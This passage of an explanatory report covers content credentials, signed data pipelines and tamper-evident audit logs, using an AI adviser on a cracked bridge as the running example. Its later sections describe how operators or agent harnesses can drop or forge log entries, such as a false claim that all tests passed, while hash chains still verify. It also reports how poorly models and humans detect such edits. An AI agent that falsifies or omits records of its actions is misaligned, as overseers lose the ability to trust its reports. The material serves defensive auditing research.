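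But the rule doesn't help someone who has a genuine picture and no credential. Young and colleagues accept that such cases may need other evidence, for example when citizens record human rights abuses. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, reports in *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) that people already dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake, and that this denial has become a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents.

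### The picture is genuine and the caption is wrong

A well-known photograph shows a meteor above a volcano, from an angle that makes the meteor seem to be heading into the crater. Someone reposted it with a caption claiming that the meteor had fallen in. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports that scientists calculated the meteor probably fell about 10 kilometres to the north, and that the photographer hadn't heard a crash. A credential on that photograph could be correct in every field and wouldn't contradict the caption.

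Places and dates stored in the file are sometimes no safer. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the credential doesn't protect. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates, and a checking tool that conforms to C2PA's standard displayed the false location without a warning. Someone could likewise give a photograph of a cracked girder in another county the coordinates of the city's bridge.

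They also replaced a picture's trusted time stamp. The stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. An honest stamping service only issues the current time, so the easiest deception is to make an old picture look recent. For example, an attacker might make a photograph of a crack that the city repaired last spring look as if it were taken after the repair.

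Young and colleagues recommend that tools ignore unprotected dates and places and show only what a secure manifest contains. Golaszewski and colleagues want the standard to protect the whole file, with extra signatures for when a photographer needs to remove a location. They report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

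Neither remedy covers words outside the file, such as the text of a social media post or the AI adviser's caption for the photograph. The engineer therefore has to check for herself that the photograph shows girder 7.

### What people think the mark means

The best evidence on how people read credentials comes from Feng and colleagues' experiment with 595 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant looked at nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, seven with images and two with videos. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again, this time with a button that opened each item's origin and edit history.

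About half the participants saw only normal credentials in the second round. The rest saw a mixture, including some marked "incomplete" (someone had edited the item without updating the record) or "invalid" (someone had tampered with the record). The researchers didn't explain these words, because a real website probably wouldn't either. The table gives the average changes between the rounds.

| Credential shown | Trust, true claim | Belief, true claim | Trust, false claim | Belief, false claim |
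|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, all credentials in the feed normal | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the two for true claims in the top row.

The right-hand columns show that credentials often made people more sceptical of false claims, especially when the history revealed that somebody had combined several pictures into one. For montages in the lifestyle category, belief fell by 0.92 points.

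The bottom row is worrying because an invalid credential reduced belief in *true* claims by well over a point. Participants treated a fault in the record as evidence against the picture, but genuine files can fail these checks too. Golaszewski and colleagues found that a picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

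The table's rows aren't directly comparable, because different posts had different credentials. But for one genuine news article, the researchers could compare people who saw a normal credential with people who saw an incomplete one. Those who saw the incomplete credential rated the article 0.48 points lower on trust and 0.43 points lower on belief. Three of the five authors worked for Adobe or the BBC, which both helped to develop C2PA, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

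A valid credential probably also makes people believe slightly more than it certifies. The same posts with the same normal credentials scored 0.08 points higher for trust and 0.09 for belief when other posts in the feed had faulty credentials. For lifestyle posts that weren't montages, credentials raised belief in the attached claims by 0.21 points without bringing it closer to the truth on average. This suggests that credentials may have made some false claims more believable as well as true ones. These effects are small, and people who rate a post twice might change their minds anyway.

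The experiment can't show whether unmarked pictures lose credibility, because every post in the second round had some kind of credential. Studies of AI labels offer indirect evidence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw an article labelled as AI-generated, and half saw it without the label. The label made the article seem less accurate.

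*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels on AI images in news posts. The labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with labelled AI images. But they also made participants more susceptible to misleading posts with real, unlabelled photographs, even though the labelling was correct. Participants apparently took the missing label as reassurance about the claim.

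*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work on this "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. Explaining the labelling policy to participants didn't remove the effect. The review also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

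If a missing "AI" label reassures people, a missing "camera" credential might worry them, especially once most pictures have one. Young and colleagues' concern about unmarked pictures is therefore plausible, but studies of AI labels can't confirm it.

### The argument over wide adoption

Supporters of credentials don't generally claim that they prove truth. *Where are you from* (Paquin, 2025) compares them to clothing labels, which are useful even though people can remove or fake them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) presents C2PA as a cornerstone of verifiable provenance that helps audiences trust the media and combats manipulation. Canon, which charges for its provenance feature, says Reuters tested two of its cameras and found that they could reliably generate authenticated provenance data.

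TV Tech's *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, by three Deloitte consultants, makes a more modest and, I think, more convincing case. It argues that credentials are most useful in a dispute or an audit, when someone needs to know who created a file and whether anyone altered it, and least useful for changing what audiences believe. The consultants advise broadcasters to start with breaking news and clips from the public, where the risk is highest.

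Credentials also become more useful as more cameras, editing programs and websites preserve them, because fewer histories have gaps and checking tools can validate more pictures. But each new user makes a picture without a credential look a bit more suspicious.

WITNESS, which took part early in C2PA's work and still supports provenance technology, warns that credentials could also expose people. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, uses seven fictional scenarios to show how. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them. In one, a documentary maker films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group. Her editing software adds her account details to every file by default, and the setting that turns this off is in a menu she has never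 opened, so her name goes out with the clip.

Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide the source. In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its identity from footage of a war zone, but the credential still identifies the software that signed the footage. The organisation's public archive carries the same software's signature, and few other groups in the region use that software, so a hostile government can infer that the footage came from the organisation.

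Some tools for checking a picture also contact an outside server, which may record who looked at which picture, when and from where. These scenarios show how the harm could happen but don't show how often it does. WITNESS had around thirty experts review the report, and the mechanisms are believable. The city has reason to care too, since a welder at the contractor's firm might want to send it a photograph of the crack without losing his job.

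The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* raises similar concerns and adds that somebody has to decide whose signatures the trust lists accept. The Forum points out that C2PA, in its own assessment of possible harms, acknowledges that its tools "may result in human rights violations". C2PA wants creators to choose whether to include personal details, but companies that build products on its standard could override that choice.

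A government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. According to WITNESS, this wouldn't require changing the standard. It would also be hard to distinguish technically from legitimate uses, such as a news agency confirming that its own staff took a picture.

Cost can also exclude people. Sony charges American customers $24.99 a year for the licence that lets a camera embed credentials. A large newspaper won't notice the cost, but a freelance photographer in a poor country might, and a bystander with an old phone can't buy the feature at all.

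Some of the privacy problems have technical remedies. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who documents abuses for a news agency. She wants to show that she works for the agency without revealing who she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, since a government might then force it to reveal her name. Paquin explores ways to give signers different degrees of privacy, from pseudonyms to full anonymity.

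But anonymity makes misuse harder to trace. If nobody can tell which camera signed a picture, it is difficult to revoke one dishonest owner's certificate without revoking everyone else's. Nikon revoked every certificate, which would still be possible with anonymous signing, but honest photographers would lose their credentials each time somebody found a new way to misuse a camera.

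## What can a signed data pipeline certify about a dataset?

A signed data pipeline can certify that named people or machines signed records stating that they carried out a series of steps on a dataset, and that nobody altered the data between those steps. It can't certify that the steps were sensible or that the first measurement was right.

The bridge's strain data pass through several systems before reaching the engineer. A sensor on girder 7 sends readings to a gateway, a small computer at the end of the bridge that forwards them over the phone network. A monitoring firm's script removes readings that look faulty, and a database stores the rest. The AI adviser then draws a chart from the database, and the chart may be all the engineer sees.

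### From the sensor to the chart

Suppose the sensor records 212, 215, 341, 213 and 214 microstrain (millionths of the steel's length). The firm's script treats any reading above 300 as an error, so it removes the 341. The earlier toy hash gives 23 for the original file and 25 for the cleaned one. The chart image has a hash of, say, 6.

| Step | Signer | Hash in | Hash out | What the city can verify |
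|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Sensor | None | 23 | The readings haven't changed since the sensor signed them |
| Forwarding | Gateway | 23 | 23 | The gateway says it passed on the same file |
| Cleaning | Monitoring firm | 23 | 25 | The firm says its script turned the first file into the second |
| Storing | Database operator | 25 | 25 | The operator says the database returned the file it received |
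| Drawing | AI adviser | 25 | 6 | The adviser says it drew this chart from that file |

The hash of each step's output should match the hash of the next step's input, so swapping a file between steps creates a mismatch. The city still has to trust the signer about what happened within a step. Even an accurate chart can mislead, for example if its vertical axis runs only from 211 to 216 and makes a tiny fluctuation look like a steep drop.

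Suppose the cleaning script runs on an analyst's laptop and signs nothing. The other four signatures still pass, including the database operator's, because the database did receive and return file 25. An engineer who checks only the signatures will find nothing wrong. If she compares the hashes, she will see that the gateway sent file 23 and the database received file 25, but she won't know, for example, whether somebody renamed a column or replaced the whole file.

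The script lowered the highest reading from 341 to 215 and the average from 239 to 213.5. That may have been correct, since a loose wire can cause spikes, but a heavy lorry can cause them too, and an engineer worried about a crack cares a lot about peaks. A signature on the cleaning step wouldn't show which of these caused the spikes, but it would identify the firm to call and the original file to ask for.

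### A common language for the steps

The sensor's maker, the monitoring firm and the city probably use different software, so they need a common way to describe what happened. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommends, which has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

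In the bridge's record, the cleaned file is an entity that "was generated by" the cleaning run, an activity that "used" the original file. The run "was associated with" the script, a software agent that "acted on behalf of" the firm. The record can also include a plan of the steps the firm intended to take, so a reviewer can compare it with what happened.

PROV treats using something and deriving something from it as different relations. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a cleaning script might open a calibration file without using its contents to correct the readings. A record that lists the calibration file as an input therefore doesn't show that anyone calibrated the readings.

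PROV describes a history but doesn't protect it. Moreau and Missier define entities as things that "may be real or imaginary", and anyone can write a PROV record of a cleaning run that never took place. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) compares several record-keeping systems and doesn't credit PROV with tamper-evident storage.

AuditWeave, Nakrani's own software library, records data processing and AI steps in one hash chain, so a reviewer can work backwards from "close the bridge" to the strain readings. It detected all 2,000 alterations that Nakrani made to finished records, which he says was expected from the design. But it relies on people recording events honestly. If the analyst deletes the 341 before the first entry, the chain will still verify.

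### Checking the whole chain

Software companies have dealt with this problem for years, because many people handle a program between its programmer and its users. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the Linux Mint operating system. Every package in the system was signed, but nothing checked the assembled disk image, and attackers who broke into a web server redirected people to a modified copy of it.

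Their remedy, in-toto (Latin for "as a whole"), uses a signed plan called a layout. The layout lists the required steps, who may sign each one, and which files must pass from one step to the next. Each party then signs an attestation for its own step, which contains the hashes of the inputs and outputs, the command that it ran, and details such as error messages. If the city used in-toto for its strain data, its checking tool would do the following:

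1. Check that the layout has the right signature and hasn't expired.
2. Look for an attestation of every step, signed with a permitted key.
3. Compare each step's outputs with the next step's inputs.
4. Run any extra inspections that the layout requires.

Without an attestation for the cleaning step, the check fails at the second stage, so the engineer doesn't have to spot the gap herself. But in-toto's standard rules apply to whole files. Someone would have to write a special inspection to enforce a rule that the script may remove at most one reading in a thousand.

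A thief who steals the monitoring firm's key, or the firm itself, can falsely attest to the cleaning step but not to the sensor's. A layout can make this harder by requiring two parties to do the same step and get the same result. Someone who gets the key that signs the layout can do much more damage, because they can redefine the entire process. The city should write and sign the layout itself, because the adviser's operator could leave out an inconvenient step.

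Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that their in-toto deployments could have addressed between 83 and 100 per cent of the past attacks they examined. That is encouraging, but the estimate comes from in-toto's designers and covers only attacks on software. It is weak evidence of how often in-toto would catch an analyst who removes readings that should have been kept.

### Where the step ran

An attestation from a laptop is weaker than one from a well-guarded server. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this difference for the process that turns source code into a finished program. The levels in SLSA's *Build* run from L0, which guarantees nothing, to L3:

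- At L1, a record of the process exists, but it may be unsigned and is "trivial to bypass or forge".
- At L2, a hosted service makes and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
- At L3, the service also keeps separate jobs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that its users write.

L3's rule about the signing key would matter for data too. If the cleaning script can access the key, anyone who can edit the script can also use the key to sign a false record of what the script did.

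SLSA doesn't grade datasets, but the city can apply it to the cleaning script, since the script is software. A high SLSA level would give the city good reason to believe that the firm ran a program built from the published source code. Somebody would still have to read that code to find the line that deletes everything above 300.

### Registering the statements

Signed statements can also disappear, or differ depending on who receives them. Suppose the monitoring firm sends the file without the 341 to the city and the file with the 341 to the bridge's insurer. Both files have valid signatures, and neither recipient knows about the other file.

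*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, proposes a public or shared register for such statements. The internet's main standards body has published the architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), as RFC 9943. The firm signs a statement about the file and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds it to a ledger that nobody should be able to rewrite, and returns a signed receipt. Many such ledgers use Merkle trees, which combine many hashes into one. The city can check the receipt without contacting the service.

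If the city and the insurer both require receipts, the firm has to register both files. Anyone with access to the ledger can then find the two statements and ask why they differ. The firm can correct a mistake by registering a new statement, but the old one stays on the ledger. The ledger might hold only hashes, which is useful if the readings are confidential.

SCITT is less helpful with statements that nobody registers. Birkholz and colleagues say it gives a standard way to confirm that sources provide a "complete history of statements" about a component, but they acknowledge that issuers can register some statements and hold back others. A ledger can therefore show at most a complete history of the statements people submitted.

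The standard focuses on software, although its design would also suit other kinds of data. Microsoft already uses SCITT's receipt format in a ledger of signed code. For the bridge, the ledger would protect much less if the firm chose which files to register after seeing them than if the sensor registered its own readings automatically.

### Running the script again

If the city has the original file and the script, it can run the script itself instead of taking the firm's word for the cleaning step. The original file has a hash of 23, and if the output has a hash of 25, the city knows that this script turns that file into the cleaned one. This is like checking a factorization by multiplying the factors, except that the city has to repeat all the work.

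This only works neatly if the step is deterministic, meaning the same input and settings always produce exactly the same output. A script that picks a random sample isn't deterministic unless someone records the starting number for its random generator. A script that writes the current date into the file will produce a different hash each day.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In the arithmetic that most computers use, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A program that splits a long sum among several processors may therefore get a slightly different answer each time. The difference is harmless, but the hashes won't match. The city can keep the software version and the order of operations the same, or it can accept any result within a small tolerance instead of comparing hashes.

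Software developers already do this. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, uses in-toto in a project where several parties build the same program and compare the results. Under SLSA, the signed record at L2 can also be based on a later rebuild.

The adviser's chart is a little harder to reproduce, because an AI may write different code each time it is asked for a chart. But if the adviser saves the code that drew the chart, the city can run it again.

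Matching hashes don't show that the cutoff of 300 was right, because a bad rule can be reproduced as reliably as a good one. Changing the rule is a more useful test. If the city raises the cutoff to 400, the reading of 341 is included again and the chart looks quite different, so the engineer can see that her decision may depend on one reading.

### Proving what a website showed

The adviser might also look up the night's temperature on a weather service's web page, because steel expands by about 12 microstrain per degree Celsius. The city would then want to know whether the page gave that temperature.

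An adviser's saved copy of a weather service's page doesn't prove that the service sent it, even if the connection was secure. TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, lets the adviser confirm that it is talking to the weather service. But the two sides then protect the page with secret keys that they both hold, so the adviser could write a fake page and protect it with the same keys. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the server doesn't have to sign the data it sends, so a visitor can't prove to anyone else where the data came from.

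DECO, a protocol that researchers at Cornell presented in 2020, solves this by splitting a key between the adviser and a verifier. If the key were 23, the adviser might hold 14 and the verifier 9, and neither would know the total. They carry out the necessary calculations together without showing each other their shares, and the website handles the connection as an ordinary visit. The adviser has to commit to the encrypted page before the verifier releases its share, so the adviser can't swap the page after getting the whole key.

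TLSNotary, an open-source project, also has the adviser and a verifier work together on the connection. The result convinces the verifier but not automatically anyone else, a limit that TLSNotary (2026) says all current protocols of this kind share. If the city runs the verifier while the adviser fetches the page, it doesn't need to trust anyone else to witness the session. Otherwise, it has to trust a notary, who acts as the verifier on its behalf. An adviser and a notary who collude can invent a page, so TLSNotary lets recipients demand signatures from several notaries.

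The project claims in its FAQ that TLSNotary "does not have trust assumptions". This applies when the recipient is the verifier, but it would mislead a city that receives the proof a week later.

TLSNotary also offers a faster method in which the verifier sits between the adviser and the website and watches the encrypted traffic. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker can fool the verifier by diverting its connection with the website to an impostor's server. PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, planned the software's first production release for the second half of 2026. When it published that plan, work on support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS, was on hold.

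These proofs certify that a particular website sent particular text during one session, but the website might still be wrong. If it publishes comments from the public, the adviser's operator could post a false temperature there and get a valid proof of it. TLSNotary also lets the adviser hide parts of the page, which protects passwords but could conceal a warning that the weather station was faulty. For a public page that hasn't changed, the engineer would do better to open it herself.

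### When the city can't repeat the work

The monitoring firm may refuse to share its original data, perhaps because its script compares girder 7 with other clients' bridges. Hardware attestation partly substitutes for rerunning the script. Birkholz and colleagues quote a NIST definition in which a device signs measurements stored in its hardware and the person who requested them checks the signature and the measurements. The measurements are typically hashes of the software the device loaded.

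So the firm runs its script inside a secure enclave, a walled-off area of a chip like the one that can protect a camera's key. The chip signs the script's hash, and the script can have the chip sign the hashes of its input and output too. The city now has evidence from the chip as well as the firm that this script produced this file. Kao's signed records have an optional place for this evidence.

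The city has to assume that the chip's manufacturer protected its keys, that the chip has no serious flaw, and that the firm can't break into a machine it owns. It also has to know which script produced the signed hash, and someone it trusts must have read that script.

The enclave also can't verify that its input is complete. If the firm deletes the 341 before feeding in the file, the chip will still sign a valid attestation. The script can prevent this by rejecting any file without the sensor's signature, which the firm can't produce for a shortened file.

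### Real data that mislead

A dishonest key holder can sign a false report. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) acknowledges this limit for signed records of AI decisions. Signed data can also mislead even if every signer is honest.

On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange that let customers borrow against their holdings. He used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, the exchange's own token. He then bought MNGO heavily on the outside exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed, and the price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour. One of his accounts showed an enormous profit on paper, and he borrowed other customers' assets against it.

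The price feed reported prices from actual trades. Signatures on every price, or a DECO proof from each exchange, would have passed verification. Using several exchanges didn't help much either, because Eisenberg could buy on all of them. The mistake was to treat a price that one buyer had pushed up for a few minutes as the token's value. A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. A judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, partly because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false statement to Mango.

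Someone could do much the same with a bridge. The contractor who wants it open might keep his heaviest lorries off it during the week it is measured. The sensor would correctly record low strain, and people could handle the data honestly at every step up to the chart.

Satellite navigation has a different weakness. Suppose the gateway adds its position to each file so that the city knows the readings came from the bridge. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, broadcasts messages about its satellites' orbits and clocks. A service called OSNMA, operational since July 2025, lets receivers check that these messages come from Galileo. But a receiver works out its position from the signals' arrival times, which OSNMA doesn't authenticate.

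The contractor can therefore put an antenna on the bridge and relay everything it picks up to a gateway in his yard, six kilometres away. The satellite messages are authentic, and the relay delays them all by the same amount, about 20 microseconds, which the receiver treats as an error in its own clock. It then calculates the position of the antenna on the bridge, although the gateway is in the yard, attached to an unloaded piece of steel. A receiver with a reasonably accurate clock can reject a recording from the day before, but a live relay with such a short delay is much harder to notice.

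### Evidence from the bridge itself

To catch these problems, the city needs to compare the readings with something outside the pipeline, such as a second gauge on the same girder. That gauge gives evidence about how far the steel stretched, whereas a provenance record describes only how the number 341 got from the sensor to the chart.

The second gauge is most useful if it doesn't share the first one's faults. Suppose each gauge is wrong on 2 days in 100. If their faults are independent, both are wrong on only 4 days in 10,000. But if half of each gauge's faults come from a shared gateway, both are wrong on at least 1 day in 100, or at least 25 times as often. A gauge from another manufacturer, with its own power supply and connection, is therefore more useful than a second copy of the first.

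A calibration record shows how a gauge performed when a laboratory stretched it by a known amount. If the laboratory applied 200 microstrain and the gauge showed 204, the gauge read 2 per cent high that day. It may have drifted since then, or the installer may have glued it on badly. The laboratory's signature protects the record from alteration, but the evidence of the gauge's accuracy comes from the comparison with a known stretch.

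Plausibility checks use what engineers already know about the structure. An unrestrained steel girder shortens by about 120 microstrain when it cools by 10 degrees, so an uncorrected gauge that shows no difference between day and night has probably come loose. A jump on one gauge but not its neighbours might be an electrical fault or a local crack, so the check shouldn't delete it automatically.

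The most direct test is to drive a lorry of known weight across the bridge. If the engineer's calculations predict a rise of 46 microstrain and the gauge shows 45, she has good reason to believe that the gauge is on the right girder and still attached. The contractor's gauge in the yard wouldn't respond. She would still want the test results signed, because somebody could alter them on the way to her desk.

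## What can an audit log prove about how the AI reached its advice?

An audit log can prove that nobody has changed its entries since someone outside the operator's control saved a fingerprint of it. It can't prove that the software recorded everything the AI did, or that the entries were true when the software wrote them. To check either, the recipient needs somebody else's record of the same events.

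An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system did. The bridge adviser's log might list its searches of the city's files, the documents it opened, the program it ran to draw the strain chart, and the notes it wrote. The engineer might be able to use the log to check, for example, whether the adviser opened the 2024 inspection report before it recommended closing the bridge, which she can't learn from the signatures on the photograph and the strain readings.

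### Why someone outside has to keep a checkpoint

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint, or link, depends on the one before. Say the log has four entries, with hashes of 5, 12, 8 and 20. The first link is 5. For each later link, the software multiplies the previous link by 10, adds the new entry's hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The four links are therefore 5, 29, 1 and 30.

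The second entry records that the adviser opened the 2024 report, which described the crack as a scratch in the paint. The operator wants to hide this from the city. If he just deletes the entry, the next link should be 25, but the log still has 1 there, so the check fails. So he recomputes the rest of the chain and gets 5, 25 and 6. The new chain passes the check just as the old one did, and if he holds the signing key, he can sign it too.

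The deletion is detectable only if someone outside had already saved the last link, 30. That saved value is called a checkpoint. With a real hash function, the operator couldn't make the shortened log end in 30. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave has this weakness because the library doesn't yet send checkpoints to anyone outside.

A checkpoint can only reveal deletions made after it was saved. If the operator deletes the entry at ten o'clock and the city saves its first checkpoint at noon, that checkpoint will match the shortened log.

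Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a way to protect the entries that a machine wrote before an intruder took it over, as summarised by Wu, Zhang and colleagues in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026). The machine computes a new secret key for each entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who arrives at noon has no key for forging the morning's entries. This is useful when an honest operator faces a break-in, but less useful when the operator wants to remove an entry.

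### Checking one entry among a million

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes an untrusted log keeper. Auditors repeatedly challenge the keeper to prove that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. With a hash chain, an auditor would have to go through all the entries in between. The paper uses a tree of hashes instead, which makes the proofs short.

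Many transparency ledgers use Merkle trees. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, called the root. The root changes if anyone modifies any record.

Here is a tree for eight entries in the adviser's log. To combine two hashes, the software multiplies the left one by 10, adds the right one and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, as in the chain.

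| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Single entries | 5, 12, 8, 20, 14, 3, 27, 9 |
| Pairs | 29, 1, 11, 15 |
| Groups of four | 27, 26 |
| Root | 32 |

The city has saved the root, 32, and wants to know whether the third entry, with a hash of 8, is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: 20, 29 and 26. The city does the following:

1. It combines 8 with 20 and gets 1.
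2. It combines 29 with that 1 and gets 27.
3. It combines 27 with 26 and gets 32, which matches the root.

The city didn't need to see the other seven entries, which helps if some concern other clients. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about twenty hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576).

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the city also saved the root when the log had six entries, which was 17 (27 combined with 11). The operator now sends 27, 11 and 15. The city combines 27 with 11 to get 17, its old root. It then combines 11 with 15 to get 26, and 27 with 26 to get 32, its new root. Because the same hashes lead to both roots, the first six entries are still there in the same order. A cheat could find numbers that fool this toy version, but couldn't do so with a real hash function.

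Crosby and Wallach measured their system at more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second, so speed shouldn't be a problem for an adviser that opens a few dozen files.

The operator might still keep two logs and send one root to the city and another to the bridge's insurer. Each would receive valid proofs. They could discover the fork by comparing roots, but one of them would have to think to do so. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype that groups records of AI decisions into signed Merkle trees, and concedes that the prototype can't rule out such forks without an outside witness. The prototype also can't reveal requests that the operator dropped before sealing a tree.

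Beshane's main concern is that a system may give its answer before its log entry is safely on disk. If the computer crashes in between, there is no record of the advice. In Beshane's tests, waiting for the disk raised the typical delay from about 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut requests per second from about 27,000 to about 240. That would hurt a busy payment service, but an engineer with an hour to decide won't notice 16 milliseconds. The prototype also returns a signed receipt for each entry, and if the city keeps the receipts, it can later demand the matching entries.

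### Why a verified log can still have gaps

These methods protect a log's integrity, meaning that its entries haven't changed. Completeness, meaning that nothing is missing, is a separate property. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain checkpoints, lists completeness as a "non-goal". The system protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that all of them do.

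Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better signatures can't fix this. They start with the operator's claim, because a claim like "our agent is safe" is too vague to check. They want the claim to specify, before anyone reads the records, the policy, the actions and dates it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

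For the bridge, the city might forbid the adviser to open files in the contractor's shared folder, because the contractor wants the bridge to stay open. The operator claims that every file the adviser opened in March came from the city's own archive. Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim like this:

- *Contradicted* means that the records establish at least one violation.
- *Supported* means that there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and that each action complied.
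- *Undecidable* covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

Their proof assumes that the operator's side writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never invents one. It also assumes that independent record keepers, such as the city's file server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the operator can't alter their records. A rule is sound if it never returns a wrong "supported" or "contradicted".

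Two versions of March could produce the same signed log. In one, the adviser opened three files, all from the archive. In the other, it opened the same three files and one of the contractor's, which is missing from the log. Any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both versions. "Supported" would be wrong if the adviser opened the contractor's file, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

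Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the operator's entries can't prove that the log includes every violating action, because an omitted action never changed anything these methods check. Stronger cryptography, such as a better hash function, won't help.

The assumption that the operator never invents entries is generous, but dropping it would only make the operator's log less informative, because even more accounts of what happened in March would fit the same log. The assumption about independent records matters more because a faulty file server could lead someone to wrongly clear or wrongly accuse the adviser.

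Refuting the claim is much easier than confirming it. If the file server shows that the adviser opened one of the contractor's files on 6 March, the claim is false, even if other records are missing. To confirm the claim, the city needs a record that would have shown the adviser opening any of the contractor's files, and the adviser must have had no way to reach them except through the server.

Refuting a claim of compliance takes more care when the violation is a missing step. Zhao and colleagues describe a made-up firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before its AI agent sends it. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the separate server that records approvals has no approval for it. Because that server's log is complete for the period, this one email refutes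 the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. The approval may have been in the lost part, so the auditor can't call this a violation.

In a third case, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The log may have dropped one, or a person may have used the same account. The city can avoid this problem by giving the adviser its own file server account that nobody else is allowed to use.

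### False logs with valid hash chains

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested real AI agents that write and repair software, whereas Zhao and colleagues didn't run an agent. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The harness normally writes the log too.

An audit of sixteen agent frameworks with public source code found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three kept a log that new entries could only extend, but the framework was still the only writer. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. An AI model read the code and had to quote the relevant lines, and a model from another company also found no such record in any of the sixteen. Human reviewers checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit didn't cover closed-source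 commercial agents, which may be different.

To see what a hash chain adds, the researchers gave one to aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model never wrote, that all the software tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider had computed it from the false records.

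SWE-agent, another widely used harness, can produce incomplete logs even when nobody has tampered with them. It accepts only one tool call (a request such as running a command or opening a file) per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection message. It does the same when a call contains a setting it doesn't accept.

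In one set of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs, and 19 runs had at least one gap. Each log still looked complete and orderly. Across all 365 unaltered logs, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. Most harnesses in the study produced reasonably good logs when nobody interfered, but a reader who has only the log can't tell whether it is misleading.

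### Can a careful reader notice?

Reading a log closely may not reveal that it has been altered. Dai and colleagues tested this with 115 logs from five harnesses. They made one change to a copy of each log, either removing an entry, rewriting one (for instance, so that a failed test appeared to pass) or adding an event that never happened. They repaired clumsy edits until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro still did slightly better than chance.

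Three AI models then judged each copy separately. Twenty human volunteers did the same, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
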